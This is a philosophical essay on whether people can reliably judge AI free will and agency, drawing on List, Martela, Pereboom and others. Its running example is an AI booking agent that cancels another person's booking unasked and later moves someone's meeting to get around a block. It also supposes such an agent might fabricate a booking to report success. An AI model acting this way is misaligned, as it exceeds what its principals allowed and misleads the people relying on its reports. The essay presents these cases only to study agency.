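# Can humans reliably judge whether an AI system has free will or genuine agency?

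## The question, and what a reliable answer would require

Free will is the capacity to choose among alternatives with the kind of control that makes the choice one's own. Agency is the broader capacity to act towards goals on the basis of representations of the world. Philosophers have argued about both since antiquity, mostly with humans in mind. Software now carries out tasks with little supervision, and its users readily describe it as making choices. To judge reliably whether that description is accurate, people would need to know what evidence to look at, what standard to apply, and how to detect mistakes.

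Suppose an office manager wants a meeting room for Thursday at two and gives the job to an AI agent, a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. No room is free, so the agent searches the calendar and finds a booking whose organiser left the company in the spring. It cancels that booking, which nobody asked it to do, and books the room. Two colleagues later read the log and agree about every event in it, but they disagree about whether the agent chose to cancel. One thinks it did, because it could have reported that no room was free and instead cancelled the booking to serve the goal. The other thinks that a program extended a text according to statistics, and that "chose" is a figure of speech.

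### What the words cover

In philosophy, "agency" usually has a narrow sense. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being has agency if it can act intentionally. The standard theory adds that the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) must cause the movement in the right way. In an example of Davidson's, a climber intends to rid himself of the weight of the man on his rope by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His intention caused the outcome he intended, but he did not act. A judge who finds that an AI system has a goal and that an outcome fits it has therefore not yet shown that the system acted.

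Genuine agency here means agency that belongs to the system itself and is not derived from the goals of its makers or users. The office manager wanted the room, but did the agent also want it in any sense, or did it only pass her goal along? There is no agreement on what would settle this. Realists about mental states require internal states that really represent the world, while instrumentalists require only that ascribing such states yields good predictions. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues instead require a unified entity that regulates its own exchange with its surroundings and keeps itself alive through its metabolism. Bacteria pass that test, but current artificial systems do not. A test that required planning might well reverse that result.

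Free will requires agency and also control over one's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes two ways philosophers have explained what makes an action "up to" a person. One is that she could have done otherwise, and the other is that she is the source of what she did. Many philosophers accept both. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) uses three conditions for free will, which are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. It illustrates them with the courts, which attribute a premeditated crime to the offender's free will but do not attribute the harm a sleepwalker causes to his free will.

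People tend to mix three related notions into this question. The first is consciousness, the presence of subjective experience. List holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since a being could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and another could have experiences without controlling anything. He grants that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness, and a judge who agrees with them will face a harder question about the booking agent.

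Moral responsibility is harder to separate from free will. List treats free will as a descriptive notion that great apes plausibly satisfy, and he holds that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. But much of the literature defines free will in terms of responsibility. The entry on free will in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual definition as the kind and degree of control that agents need to deserve blame or praise. Two people who seem to disagree about whether the booking agent has free will may therefore be disagreeing about whether it makes sense to blame it. Separating the two questions, as List does, lets a judge look for control before anyone has settled who is responsible for the cancelled booking.

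Engineers use "autonomy" in a more modest sense. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without a user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from what the system can do. They define "agency" broadly, as any capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an intention is whatever impels the action. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency, while an agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The fact that nobody was watching when the booking disappeared concerns autonomy in this sense and doesn't settle the colleagues' dispute.

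### How an AI agent produces an action

A language model is a mathematical function. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the function computes, and these usually stay fixed when the model is in use. Software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the function computes a probability for every token that could come next.

A sampling step then picks one. Suppose the text so far ends "No room is free. I will", and the model assigns 0.6 to "cancel", 0.3 to "ask" and 0.1 to everything else together. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the next word is "cancel", and if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, the next word is "ask". The program adds the word to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The same text, weights and drawn number produce the same word, barring small differences in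 how the hardware orders its arithmetic. Developers can also turn off the random draw and always take the most likely token.

The model itself only produces text, but it can act through tools, which are programs such as a calendar or a browser that its output can start. When the tokens form a command in an agreed format, the surrounding program executes the command and adds the result to the text, for example that a booking has been cancelled and the room is free. The model then computes the next tokens from this longer text. The loop runs until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Whatever the program stores and later feeds back in serves as memory.

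It is not obvious which part of this process would count as a decision. The command to cancel runs over several tokens, so no single draw is the decision. The command's probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it, so ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.6. The manager's request and the reasoning the model wrote out beforehand both shifted all these probabilities. Both colleagues can accept this whole description. The first will add that the process as a whole amounts to a choice, and the second that the word "choice" refers to nothing in it.

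### Three positions on free will

Behind that exchange stands an old argument about determinism, the thesis that earlier events completely cause every event.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Its classical defenders, including Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, held that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. The standard counterexample is Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself even to choose to go outside. He would have gone out had he chosen to, but he is clearly not free to go. Later compatibilists therefore look at how the action came about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind it be receptive to reasons, including moral ones, and that it would produce a different action in response to some sufficient reason. Others require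 that the person identify with the motive that moved her. In the meeting room case, a compatibilist could investigate whether the agent would have left the booking alone if the calendar had shown that people were using the room. If so, it would meet part of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement, but not the part about moral reasons.

Libertarianism (no relation to the political doctrine) holds that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. The best-known argument for incompatibility is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen put roughly as follows. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past; neither of these is up to us; so our acts are not up to us either. A second argument concerns manipulation. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who designs a zygote so that it will grow into a man who commits a particular murder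 thirty years later, by his own deliberation and from motives he endorses. Many people judge that he is not responsible, although he meets the compatibilist's conditions. A company that trains a model towards chosen behaviour looks rather like the goddess, so the argument has a practical relevance to AI that it lacks in the human case. Libertarians do not think that chance alone makes a choice free. Some require that the person's reasons cause the choice without making it inevitable, and others that the person herself cause it, over and above her reasons. The random number used to sample a model's output does not meet either requirement.

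In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom define free-will scepticism as a family of views that take seriously the possibility that human beings lack the control they would need to truly deserve praise or blame. Some sceptics rely on determinism, but Galen Strawson's argument does not. He argues that people act as they do because of how they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an act they would have to be responsible for how they are. For that, they would have to have chosen how they are, for reasons they had also chosen, and so on without end. Critics reply that freedom belongs primarily to actions and only derivatively to character, or that it grows by degrees as earlier choices shape a person. If Strawson is right, neither the booking agent nor the office manager has free will, so his conclusion does not distinguish between them.

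In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 59.2% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave other answers. (The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) List cites the result as "almost 60%" when he argues that deterministic hardware does not by itself exclude free will. That is a fair use of the result, with some reservations. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey, and the invitations went only to regular faculty in six English-speaking countries and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. The question concerned free will in general and did not mention machines. Compatibilists also disagree about what freedom requires, and List rejects the versions that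 do not require the ability to do otherwise. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth.

### Reliability and validity

If a kitchen scale shows 1,050 grams all three times you weigh the same kilogram of flour, it is reliable because its readings are consistent, but it is not valid because they are wrong. If the readings vary between 800 and 1,200 grams, the scale is not reliable, and any single reading is of little use even if the average is correct.

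Judgements about AI systems are reliable if different judges agree, which can be measured statistically, if one judge gives the same answer a month later, and if rewording the question doesn't change the answer. They are valid if they track whether the system actually has free will or agency. The two colleagues already disagree with each other, and the evidence from human cases is not encouraging. In an experiment described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe told participants about a deterministic universe. When asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be morally responsible, 86% said no. Other participants read about a man in the same universe who burns down his house with his wife and children inside, and 72% held him responsible. Researchers still disagree about which answer shows what people really think.

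Validity is the harder problem because there is no confirmed case of artificial free will to test judges against, and it is hard to see who could confirm one. Philosophers do not share a definition of free will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) remarks that "there is probably no single concept of it". A healthy adult might serve as the reference, but sceptics deny that even adults have free will, and a judge who recognises it in adults may be responding to a face or a voice. Clear negative cases are easier to find. Almost everyone agrees that a thermostat has no free will, so a judge who credits it with some has made a mistake. But this test catches only judges who attribute free will too readily, since one who answers "no" to everything would pass.

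We can still check a verdict indirectly. It should stay the same when the question is only rephrased, and it should change when someone alters the part of the system it supposedly rests on. Narrower properties allow a better test. For example, an engineer can build a system with a known goal and see whether the judge finds it. Success would show that the judge can detect goals, but not whether having goals is enough for free will or genuine agency.

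### Conditions, threshold and the two errors

A judge's standard consists of the conditions a system must meet to count as an agent or as free, and the threshold of evidence the judge requires before saying that it meets them. List sets three conditions. His threshold is that nobody should attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. A chess computer falls short of this threshold because, although one can describe it as choosing the best move, a plain rule that maps each position to the next explains its behaviour equally well.

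The distinction helps to locate disagreements. If the second colleague requires consciousness and the first does not, their conditions differ, and more logs will not bring them to agree. They may instead both require only that the cancelling depended on the goal. If the log satisfies one of them but the other wants to see the task run again with a different goal, their thresholds differ, and more evidence can help. One person can also change either part of their standard. Someone who asked for planning and was shown it changes the conditions if they then ask for consciousness, or raises the threshold if they ask for a hundred more examples.

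A judge can err by seeing an agent where there is none or by missing one that is there. People are prone to the first mistake. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers explain the movements of animated shapes by desires and intentions. This mistake can obscure who is accountable, which Feng and colleagues note is already harder to trace when AI systems act autonomously. If the office blames the agent, it might not ask who gave the agent permission to cancel other people's bookings. The second mistake can leave people unprepared for what the agent does next. Suppose the office blocks the cancel command and considers the matter closed, and the following week the agent frees a room by moving someone's meeting to Friday. A person who had recognised that the agent was pursuing a goal by whatever means were available would have expected something like this. Some would add that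 a real agent has a claim to consideration, though this needs a moral premise that agency alone may not supply.

Raising the threshold for treating a system as an agent makes false alarms rarer and misses more frequent. The right threshold depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose *p* is the judge's probability that the system meets the conditions, *F* is the harm of wrongly treating it as an agent, and *M* is the harm of wrongly failing to. Treating it as an agent has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not doing so has an expected harm of *pM*, so treating it as an agent does less expected harm whenever *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, a probability above 0.2 is enough; if a false alarm is four times as harmful, the probability must exceed 0.8. Someone setting the system's permissions may reasonably use the low figure while someone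 assigning blame uses the high one, even if they agree about what the system is, because the harms affect how to treat it but are not evidence about its nature.

To do better than the two colleagues, a judge first has to settle the conditions for free will or agency, because until then nothing counts as evidence. The next step is to decide whether being computed is enough to rule out agency, because if it is, there is no point in reading logs. The standard then has to stay the same while the judge applies it, or change for a defensible reason. After that, the judge can weigh the evidence, starting with what the system does and what it reports about itself, then formal measures of goal-directedness, then interventions that change part of the mechanism to see what else changes. Testing the judges' consistency comes last, because it requires a settled question to put to them.

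## Choosing the conditions for agency and free will

The verdict on an AI agent depends first on the conditions the judge chooses. If the booking agent only needs to have had a goal and options, and to have taken one of those options because of the goal, there is a good case that it chose to cancel. If it must also have set the goal itself, that case fails, because the goal came from the office manager. Philosophers have defended both lenient and strict conditions. List's conditions are a convenient starting point because they are among the more lenient and he states them precisely.

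### List's three conditions

The first of List's conditions is intentional agency, the capacity to act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states, and neither definition mentions feeling. The second condition, alternative possibilities, requires that the system have more than one course of action open to it. The third, causal control, requires that the system's own beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. List assumes, leaving room for fine-tuning, that a system has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions.

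Critics doubt that language models meet even the first condition. A model may answer the same question inconsistently when the wording changes, and training only fits its outputs statistically to its inputs, so it is not obvious that anything inside it plays the role of a belief. List responds with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but representing the world accurately helps with prediction, so a model may well learn to do so as a by-product. Whether it has is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that encode coordinates in space and time. This finding is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, since a model can represent where cities are without having any goals.

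On List's view, a judge who grants the first condition has more or less granted the second. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could pick among several parties, compared them against her preferences, and chose one on that basis. The explanation makes no sense unless she had those options. The options exist at the level of description where goals and choices appear, so deterministic hardware and predictable behaviour don't remove them.

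Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's, sometimes dropped this condition. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other when he took his stand against the Church. People still regard that stand as free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

For causal control, List requires two counterfactual statements to be true of the state that supposedly caused the action:

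1. If the system did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the system had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

When a committee member raises her arm to vote, her intention to vote "yes" passes both tests. The exact pattern of neural firing behind the movement fails the first, because her arm would still have gone up if a slightly different pattern had carried the same intention. The intention that unnerved Davidson's climber fails the second, because on another day he probably would not have loosened his grip. To apply the first test to the booking agent, someone could keep the calendar the same and ask only for a list of free rooms. If the agent still cancels the old booking, the goal of getting a room did not make the difference. For the second test, someone could ask for a room on Friday, with another abandoned booking in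 the way, and see whether the agent cancels again.

List takes his method from Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be usefully and extensively predicted this way is by definition an intentional system. List instead treats successful prediction and explanation as evidence that the system is one. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity is not the same thing as the success of that explanation. On Dennett's definition, someone who can predict an AI system well in this way cannot be wrong to call it an intentional system. On List's version they can be, because the evidence could be misleading.

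MacBride (2023), in *Choice Paralysis*, argues that List's treatment of his first two conditions leaves free will inadequately explained because intentional content may be indeterminate, meaning that the same behaviour can fit several assignments of beliefs and goals equally well. The booking agent may have wanted the manager to have a room, or it may have wanted only to finish with a message that reported success. In the second case, inventing a booking would also have been one of its options. If nothing determines which goal it had, it is hard to say what it was choosing between. List could reply that further tests would narrow down the candidates, as they do with people, though they might never leave exactly one.

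### Martela's claim and the Voyager agent

List does not claim that any existing system meets his conditions, but Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, claims that current ones do. In a 2025 journal article, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he applies List's conditions to two agents built on language models, a fictitious assassin drone called Spitenik and a real system from 2023 called Voyager.

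In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's language model GPT-4 uses text and program code to control a character in Minecraft, a video game without a fixed aim in which players gather materials, craft tools and explore. To choose a task at the start of each cycle, the surrounding program sends GPT-4 a description of the character's inventory, surroundings, health and hunger, together with the tasks it has completed and failed, and GPT-4 replies with the next task. A character in a desert, for example, should collect sand and cactus before iron.

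GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task. The game runs it, and any error messages go into the next prompt. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, received an error that no such item exists, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. Voyager stores working programs in a library and retrieves the five most relevant for each new task. If four rounds of rewriting do not solve a task, Voyager moves on to a different one.

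Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. It made iron tools in all three test runs and a diamond tool in one. In a new world, starting with an empty inventory, it completed four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt. The comparison agents completed none of them, though one completed some after the researchers gave it Voyager's library. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed throughout, so whatever Voyager learned is in the library and the record of past tasks. Voyager is a modest system by 2026 standards, but it is unusually easy to inspect because its makers published its prompts.

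Martela argues that supposing Voyager and the drone have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions is "the best (and only viable) way" to explain their behaviour. His general test, given in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, is that something has free will if we cannot understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks his conclusion about these two cases applies broadly to the language-model agents now available. He calls what they have "functional free will" and distinguishes it from consciousness and from "physical free will", in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

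List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will. He thinks the term "functional free will" wrongly suggests a lesser kind. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with, and he would simply call it free will.

Martela's argument about actual agents rests on Voyager. The other case, a fictitious drone, behaves however the story requires, so it can illustrate how a machine might meet the conditions but is not evidence that any machine does. Martela also moves directly from what observers must assume about an agent to what the agent has. This is closer to Dennett's definition than to List's use of explanation as evidence. A reader who follows List would treat the same findings as support for the conclusion, to be weighed against other evidence.

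### Goals of its own

Many people would object that Voyager and the booking agent pursue somebody else's goals. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes reserving the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". One way to spell this out is to require that the system's goals do not come from a human.

Keshet defends a related condition in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which a mind has by itself, from derived intentionality, which a thing has because minds use or interpret it. The words in a recipe are about flour only because people read them that way. Keshet holds that a language model's apparent intentionality is also derived, that the model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that random sampling adds variety but not choice. He concludes that such models lack the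 form of free will that matters for moral responsibility.

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology object to List because of where an AI system's goals come from. They follow Robert Kane, a libertarian who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. In their view, a goal that a developer wrote remains the developer's, however cleverly the system pursues it, so List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy". They say strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which they think is impossible without consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. They warn that calling current systems free would let developers claim that "the system decided, not us".

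That warning is a reason to use the word "free" carefully, but it doesn't bear on whether a system is free. The two philosophers also charge List with treating high-level descriptions as just convenient summaries. This charge doesn't seem to apply to his view, because he insists that the capacities are real and that high-level states cause actions. Their point about origins is harder to dismiss. List replies that nobody controls the whole history that shaped their personality and preferences, so a condition that strict would leave humans without free will too.

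But a human assistant who books the room also got the goal from the manager, and nobody doubts that the assistant acts. A critic can respond that the assistant had his own reasons to adopt the goal, such as his wages, while the AI agent had none. If that is the difference, the origin of the goal matters less than whether the agent could have declined it.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than as a single threshold: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy in exercising the others. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has some of these capacities to a modest degree. Chai and Railton accept that humans mostly set the end goals of today's AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and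 carry out plans. But they point out that the idea of agency doesn't require this, and that animals and people modify their end goals as well as their plans. On this approach, the manager's setting the goal limits the booking agent's agency but doesn't rule it out.

A stricter condition is that an agent's goals must be authentically its own. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) draws on theories of personal autonomy that require both authenticity and competency. An agent's values are authentic if they are its own and do not result from manipulation or oppression. Competency includes the ability to reflect critically on those values and revise them, as well as attitudes such as self-respect. The agent also needs a worthwhile range of options. In an example from Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a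 pit is not directing his own life, because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack all this. They compare the systems to people formed by strong oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. But people shaped by oppression still act and choose, even if they fall short of full autonomy. The comparison therefore supports denying AI systems full autonomy, which Formosa and colleagues place at the far end of a spectrum, but gives much less support to denying them agency.

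They argue separately that current systems lack agency because these systems only optimise outcomes that someone specified in advance and do not learn from experience as they go. The point about learning fits a bare language model better than it fits Voyager, whose behaviour changes as its library grows, although the model's weights do not change. List holds that any free will belongs to the whole AI system, just as a person has free will and the brain does not. A judge who assesses only the model will therefore miss whatever the memory and tools contribute.

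### Self-maintenance

Enactive theories, which hold that cognition arises from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, give a biological account of what AI systems lack. A bacterium has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone is watching. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes how this need gives an organism its own norms, because food sustains it and poison threatens it.

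Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. In supervised learning, where humans label the correct answers, neither is true. A control system such as a thermostat continuously tracks its distance from a target, but someone else set the target. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward and can judge a whole sequence of actions by its results, but the designers still choose the reward. Research on intrinsic motivation goes further by rewarding a system for, say, getting better at predicting its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that AI systems still lack norms that arise from their own organisation, and they describe full enactive autonomy as "unrealized".

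It is unclear how to apply this condition to a machine. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether an artificial agent would have to maintain its battery charge, its hardware or its learned skills, and a judge cannot use the condition until someone decides. People can also choose to act against their own self-maintenance. A hunger striker deliberately acts against her body's survival, and most people would regard that as a clear exercise of agency. An enactivist can answer that only a being with needs has anything to refuse. That may well explain how human agency arose, but showing that agency cannot arise in any other way would take a further argument.

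### Initiative and authority

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not regard AI systems as acting on their own, because humans initiate, supervise and manage what they do. A self-driving car, for example, does nothing until someone gives it a destination. Nyholm preferred to speak of collaborations between humans and robots.

List replies that a system can have free will while it is active, even if it needs a prompt to become active, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant. He adds that initiative comes in degrees. A military drone that watches a coastline for a long period, and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance, takes initiative in a way that a chatbot answering one question does not. This reply supports List's claim about free will but leaves much of Nyholm's point unanswered, since Nyholm is concerned with whether the machine acts independently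 of the people who started it.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task. All the agents fell into cycles of reflection and planning, with patterns that differed between models. None tried to escape or asked for more capabilities. These agents can be active without an assignment, but the experiment does not establish independent initiative. The researchers had set up a program that ran the agents in cycles, and they attribute the behaviour to training on human text, not to self-awareness.

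Ferreira, who works at the company Wyrde AI, thinks most current agents are better at carrying out tasks than at deciding whether anything needs doing (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, 2026). He calls this decision the activation problem, which includes choosing whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing.

Ferreira also proposes a test of autonomy that depends on whether an agent acts under a mandate, not on where its goals came from. A mandate is a person's authorisation for the agent to act on their behalf, which they can revoke. That person is the agent's principal, and the agent's agency is delegated. An agent with no mandate is autonomous, even if humans gave it its goals and an owner can switch it off. By this test, a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, but the booking agent and a coding agent that completes a task for a developer are not.

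Ferreira counts both delegated and autonomous systems as agents, so requiring genuine agents to have no principal goes further than he does. The reason for the requirement would be that a system acting under someone else's authority never acts simply for itself. But solicitors and civil servants also act under mandates that others can revoke, and they plainly make choices. The office manager could also revoke the booking agent's mandate with one email without changing anything inside the agent, and it would be odd if that gave it free will. The requirement does have a practical advantage, since two judges could usually agree on whether the agent meets it by checking who authorised what.

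### The worry about designers

Mele's story of the goddess who designs a zygote raises a more general worry about origins. If the man who develops from the zygote is not free because of how she produced him, and if he does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is free. Mele takes no side on whether free will is compatible with determinism.

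Derk Pereboom's four-case argument reaches a similar conclusion more gradually. In each case, Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists set for acting freely. In Case 1, neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way and did not interfere again. In Case 3, strict training in his home and community made him selfish. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is large enough to change the verdict, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

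A trained language model seems closest to Cases 2 and 3. Its developers chose the training data and rewarded the behaviour they wanted, then left it to respond to users. If an engineer altered its internal state while it was working, that would be closer to Case 1.

Compatibilists reply to Pereboom in two ways, with different consequences for AI. The hard-line reply accepts that the cases are alike and denies that manipulation makes Plum unfree. Everyone begins life with a psychological make-up they did not control, and if that ruled out freedom, nobody could become free. On this view, a model's training by a company is no reason to deny it free will, although the model might fail other conditions.

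The soft-line reply is that the cases differ in a relevant way. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation by another agent changes the causal process behind the behaviour so much that the behaviour no longer counts as an exercise of intentional agency. An ordinary deterministic process does not have this effect. If we extend this reasoning to AI, behaviour that an engineer steers as it happens would not be the system's own, but behaviour that results from training completed months earlier might be.

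A compatibilist could instead say that Plum is unfree whenever another agent planned his character. This condition would deny freedom to trained models while preserving it for ordinary people, and anyone who uses the manipulation argument to reach both conclusions needs something like it. Pereboom objects that Plum would seem no more responsible if the manipulation came from a machine that had formed by chance. This suggests that another agent's plans were not what made him unfree in the original case.

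The stories also have limits as evidence about AI. The goddess intends one particular murder, whereas nobody at the company that trained the booking agent's model planned the cancelled booking. Plum meets the compatibilist's conditions by stipulation, but whether any AI system meets them is disputed. If a system does not respond to reasons, nobody needs a manipulation argument to deny that it is free. Pereboom's conclusion concerns the control that a person needs to deserve blame, so someone who separates free will from responsibility, as List does, could accept it and still say that Plum chose freely.

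### Voyager under each set of conditions

Martela describes agents like Voyager as creating goals for themselves. The prompts only partly support this. GPT-4 proposes each task, but Wang and colleagues supplied the instruction "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later paper that builds on the system, adds that the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources from wood up to diamond.

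| Condition | What bears on it in Voyager | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, options and control (List, Martela) | It proposes tasks that suit its situation and rewrites programs that fail | Yes for Martela; for List, only if this explains it clearly better than a description without choices |
| No human behind its goals | GPT-4 proposes the tasks, but the researchers wrote the ultimate goal | No |
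| Self-maintenance (Rafiee and Sutton) | It can keep a game character fed, but does not maintain itself | No |
| Authentic shaping of its goals (Formosa and colleagues) | It has no means of revising the ultimate goal | No |
| Initiative (Nyholm) | The researchers start each run, but do not assign the tasks within it | No for the run, yes for the tasks |
| No principal (Ferreira) | It explores a game and serves nobody in particular, though its owners can stop it | Probably yes |
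| No designer behind its choices | OpenAI trained the model and the researchers wrote the prompts, but nobody intervenes during a run | No if design excludes freedom; otherwise the other conditions decide |

People can disagree about these verdicts while agreeing on every fact in the middle column. Voyager fails the condition about the origin of its goals but probably passes the one about a principal, although both seem to express the idea that a real agent works for itself. A judge who looks at single tasks finds initiative, while one who looks at the whole run does not.

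List's own verdict is the hardest to determine, because it depends on how well the alternatives explain Voyager. One alternative is that GPT-4 continues text as people writing about Minecraft would. Players usually progress from wood to stone, iron and diamond, so this explanation and the goal-based one predict much of the same behaviour. Their predictions would differ if someone altered the game so that the usual order no longer led to new discoveries. A system that pursues discovery should then change its order of tasks once it has feedback, while one that only reproduces familiar sequences should keep to the old order. The switch from the acacia axe to a wooden one shows that Voyager responds to feedback about how to do a task, but not that the goal of discovery governs which tasks it takes on. The experiments in *Voyager* measured how much the system could find and make, and leave both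 explanations open.

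## What it shows that the behaviour is computed

Someone could answer "no" in every row of the table on the grounds that Voyager is a program and programs don't choose anything. The colleague who called "chose" a figure of speech took much the same view of the booking agent. If this view is right, a judge doesn't need to compare conditions, because knowing that the behaviour is computed is enough to answer "no".

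Rehak (2025) gives a strong recent version of the argument in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. Rehak argues that an agent, unlike a tool, needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems, on this view, get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. Even the variation in a chatbot's outputs is a design decision, because developers deliberately built in random parameters. Rehak attributes surprising behaviour, such as the crashes that high-frequency trading programs have caused, to complex randomness or error. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as they would any tool.

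Parts of this argument have little to do with computation. Whether a system has internal representations is an empirical question, and the units that Gurnee and Tegmark found for places and times count against the claim that no AI system has them. Whether a decision has to be conscious depends on the judge's conditions. The rest of the argument infers a lack of choice from how the behaviour comes about. It combines three claims: that earlier states of the system determine what it does, that someone who knew the program could predict it, and that people programmed it. Some of these can be true without the others. Earlier states determine a planet's orbit and astronomers can predict it, but nobody programmed it. Each claim also needs testing on humans, since an argument that would also rule out human choice cannot show how machines differ from people.

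### Determinism and chance

Brains are also made of parts that choose nothing. List quotes Dennett's remark that every cell in a human body is "a mindless mechanism" and concludes that, if people have free will, being mechanical cannot by itself rule it out in an AI system. Some scientists conclude instead that being mechanical rules out free will in people too. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, quotes Stephen Hawking, who pointed to operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation of the brain creates a desire to move a hand or foot. Hawking inferred that humans are "no more than biological machines" and that free will is an illusion. That position is consistent, but it means that the booking agent and the office manager lack free will for the same reason.

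Rehak adds that the conclusion holds only as long as there is no artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abstract thought, motivation and consciousness. If such a system ran on an ordinary computer, its behaviour would be just as deterministic as a chatbot's. Rehak notes that many experts doubt a digital computer could ever support one. But if a digital computer could, something other than determinism must exclude today's systems.

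Anyone who uses determinism to deny free will only to machines has to hold that human actions are not determined. Physics doesn't rule this out. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, a photon that hits a semi-transparent mirror has a 50% chance of passing through, and nothing in the history of the universe determines whether it will. Other interpretations posit hidden variables that do determine it. As List points out in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, quantum mechanics also hasn't been reconciled with general relativity, so a final theory could be deterministic or indeterministic. But if nature is indeterministic, an engineer could connect a language model's sampling step to a device with such a mirror. The model's output would then be as undetermined as anything in nature, but few people would think this made it free.

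Lloyd traces the hope that chance might rescue free will to Epicurus, who gave atoms an occasional random swerve. In 1928 the physicist Arthur Eddington declared that quantum theory had removed the scientific objection to free will, and Arthur Compton proposed a mechanism that would amplify quantum fluctuations until they could affect the brain. Both later backed away from the idea. Lloyd observes that people who toss a coin because they can't decide are leaving the decision to the coin.

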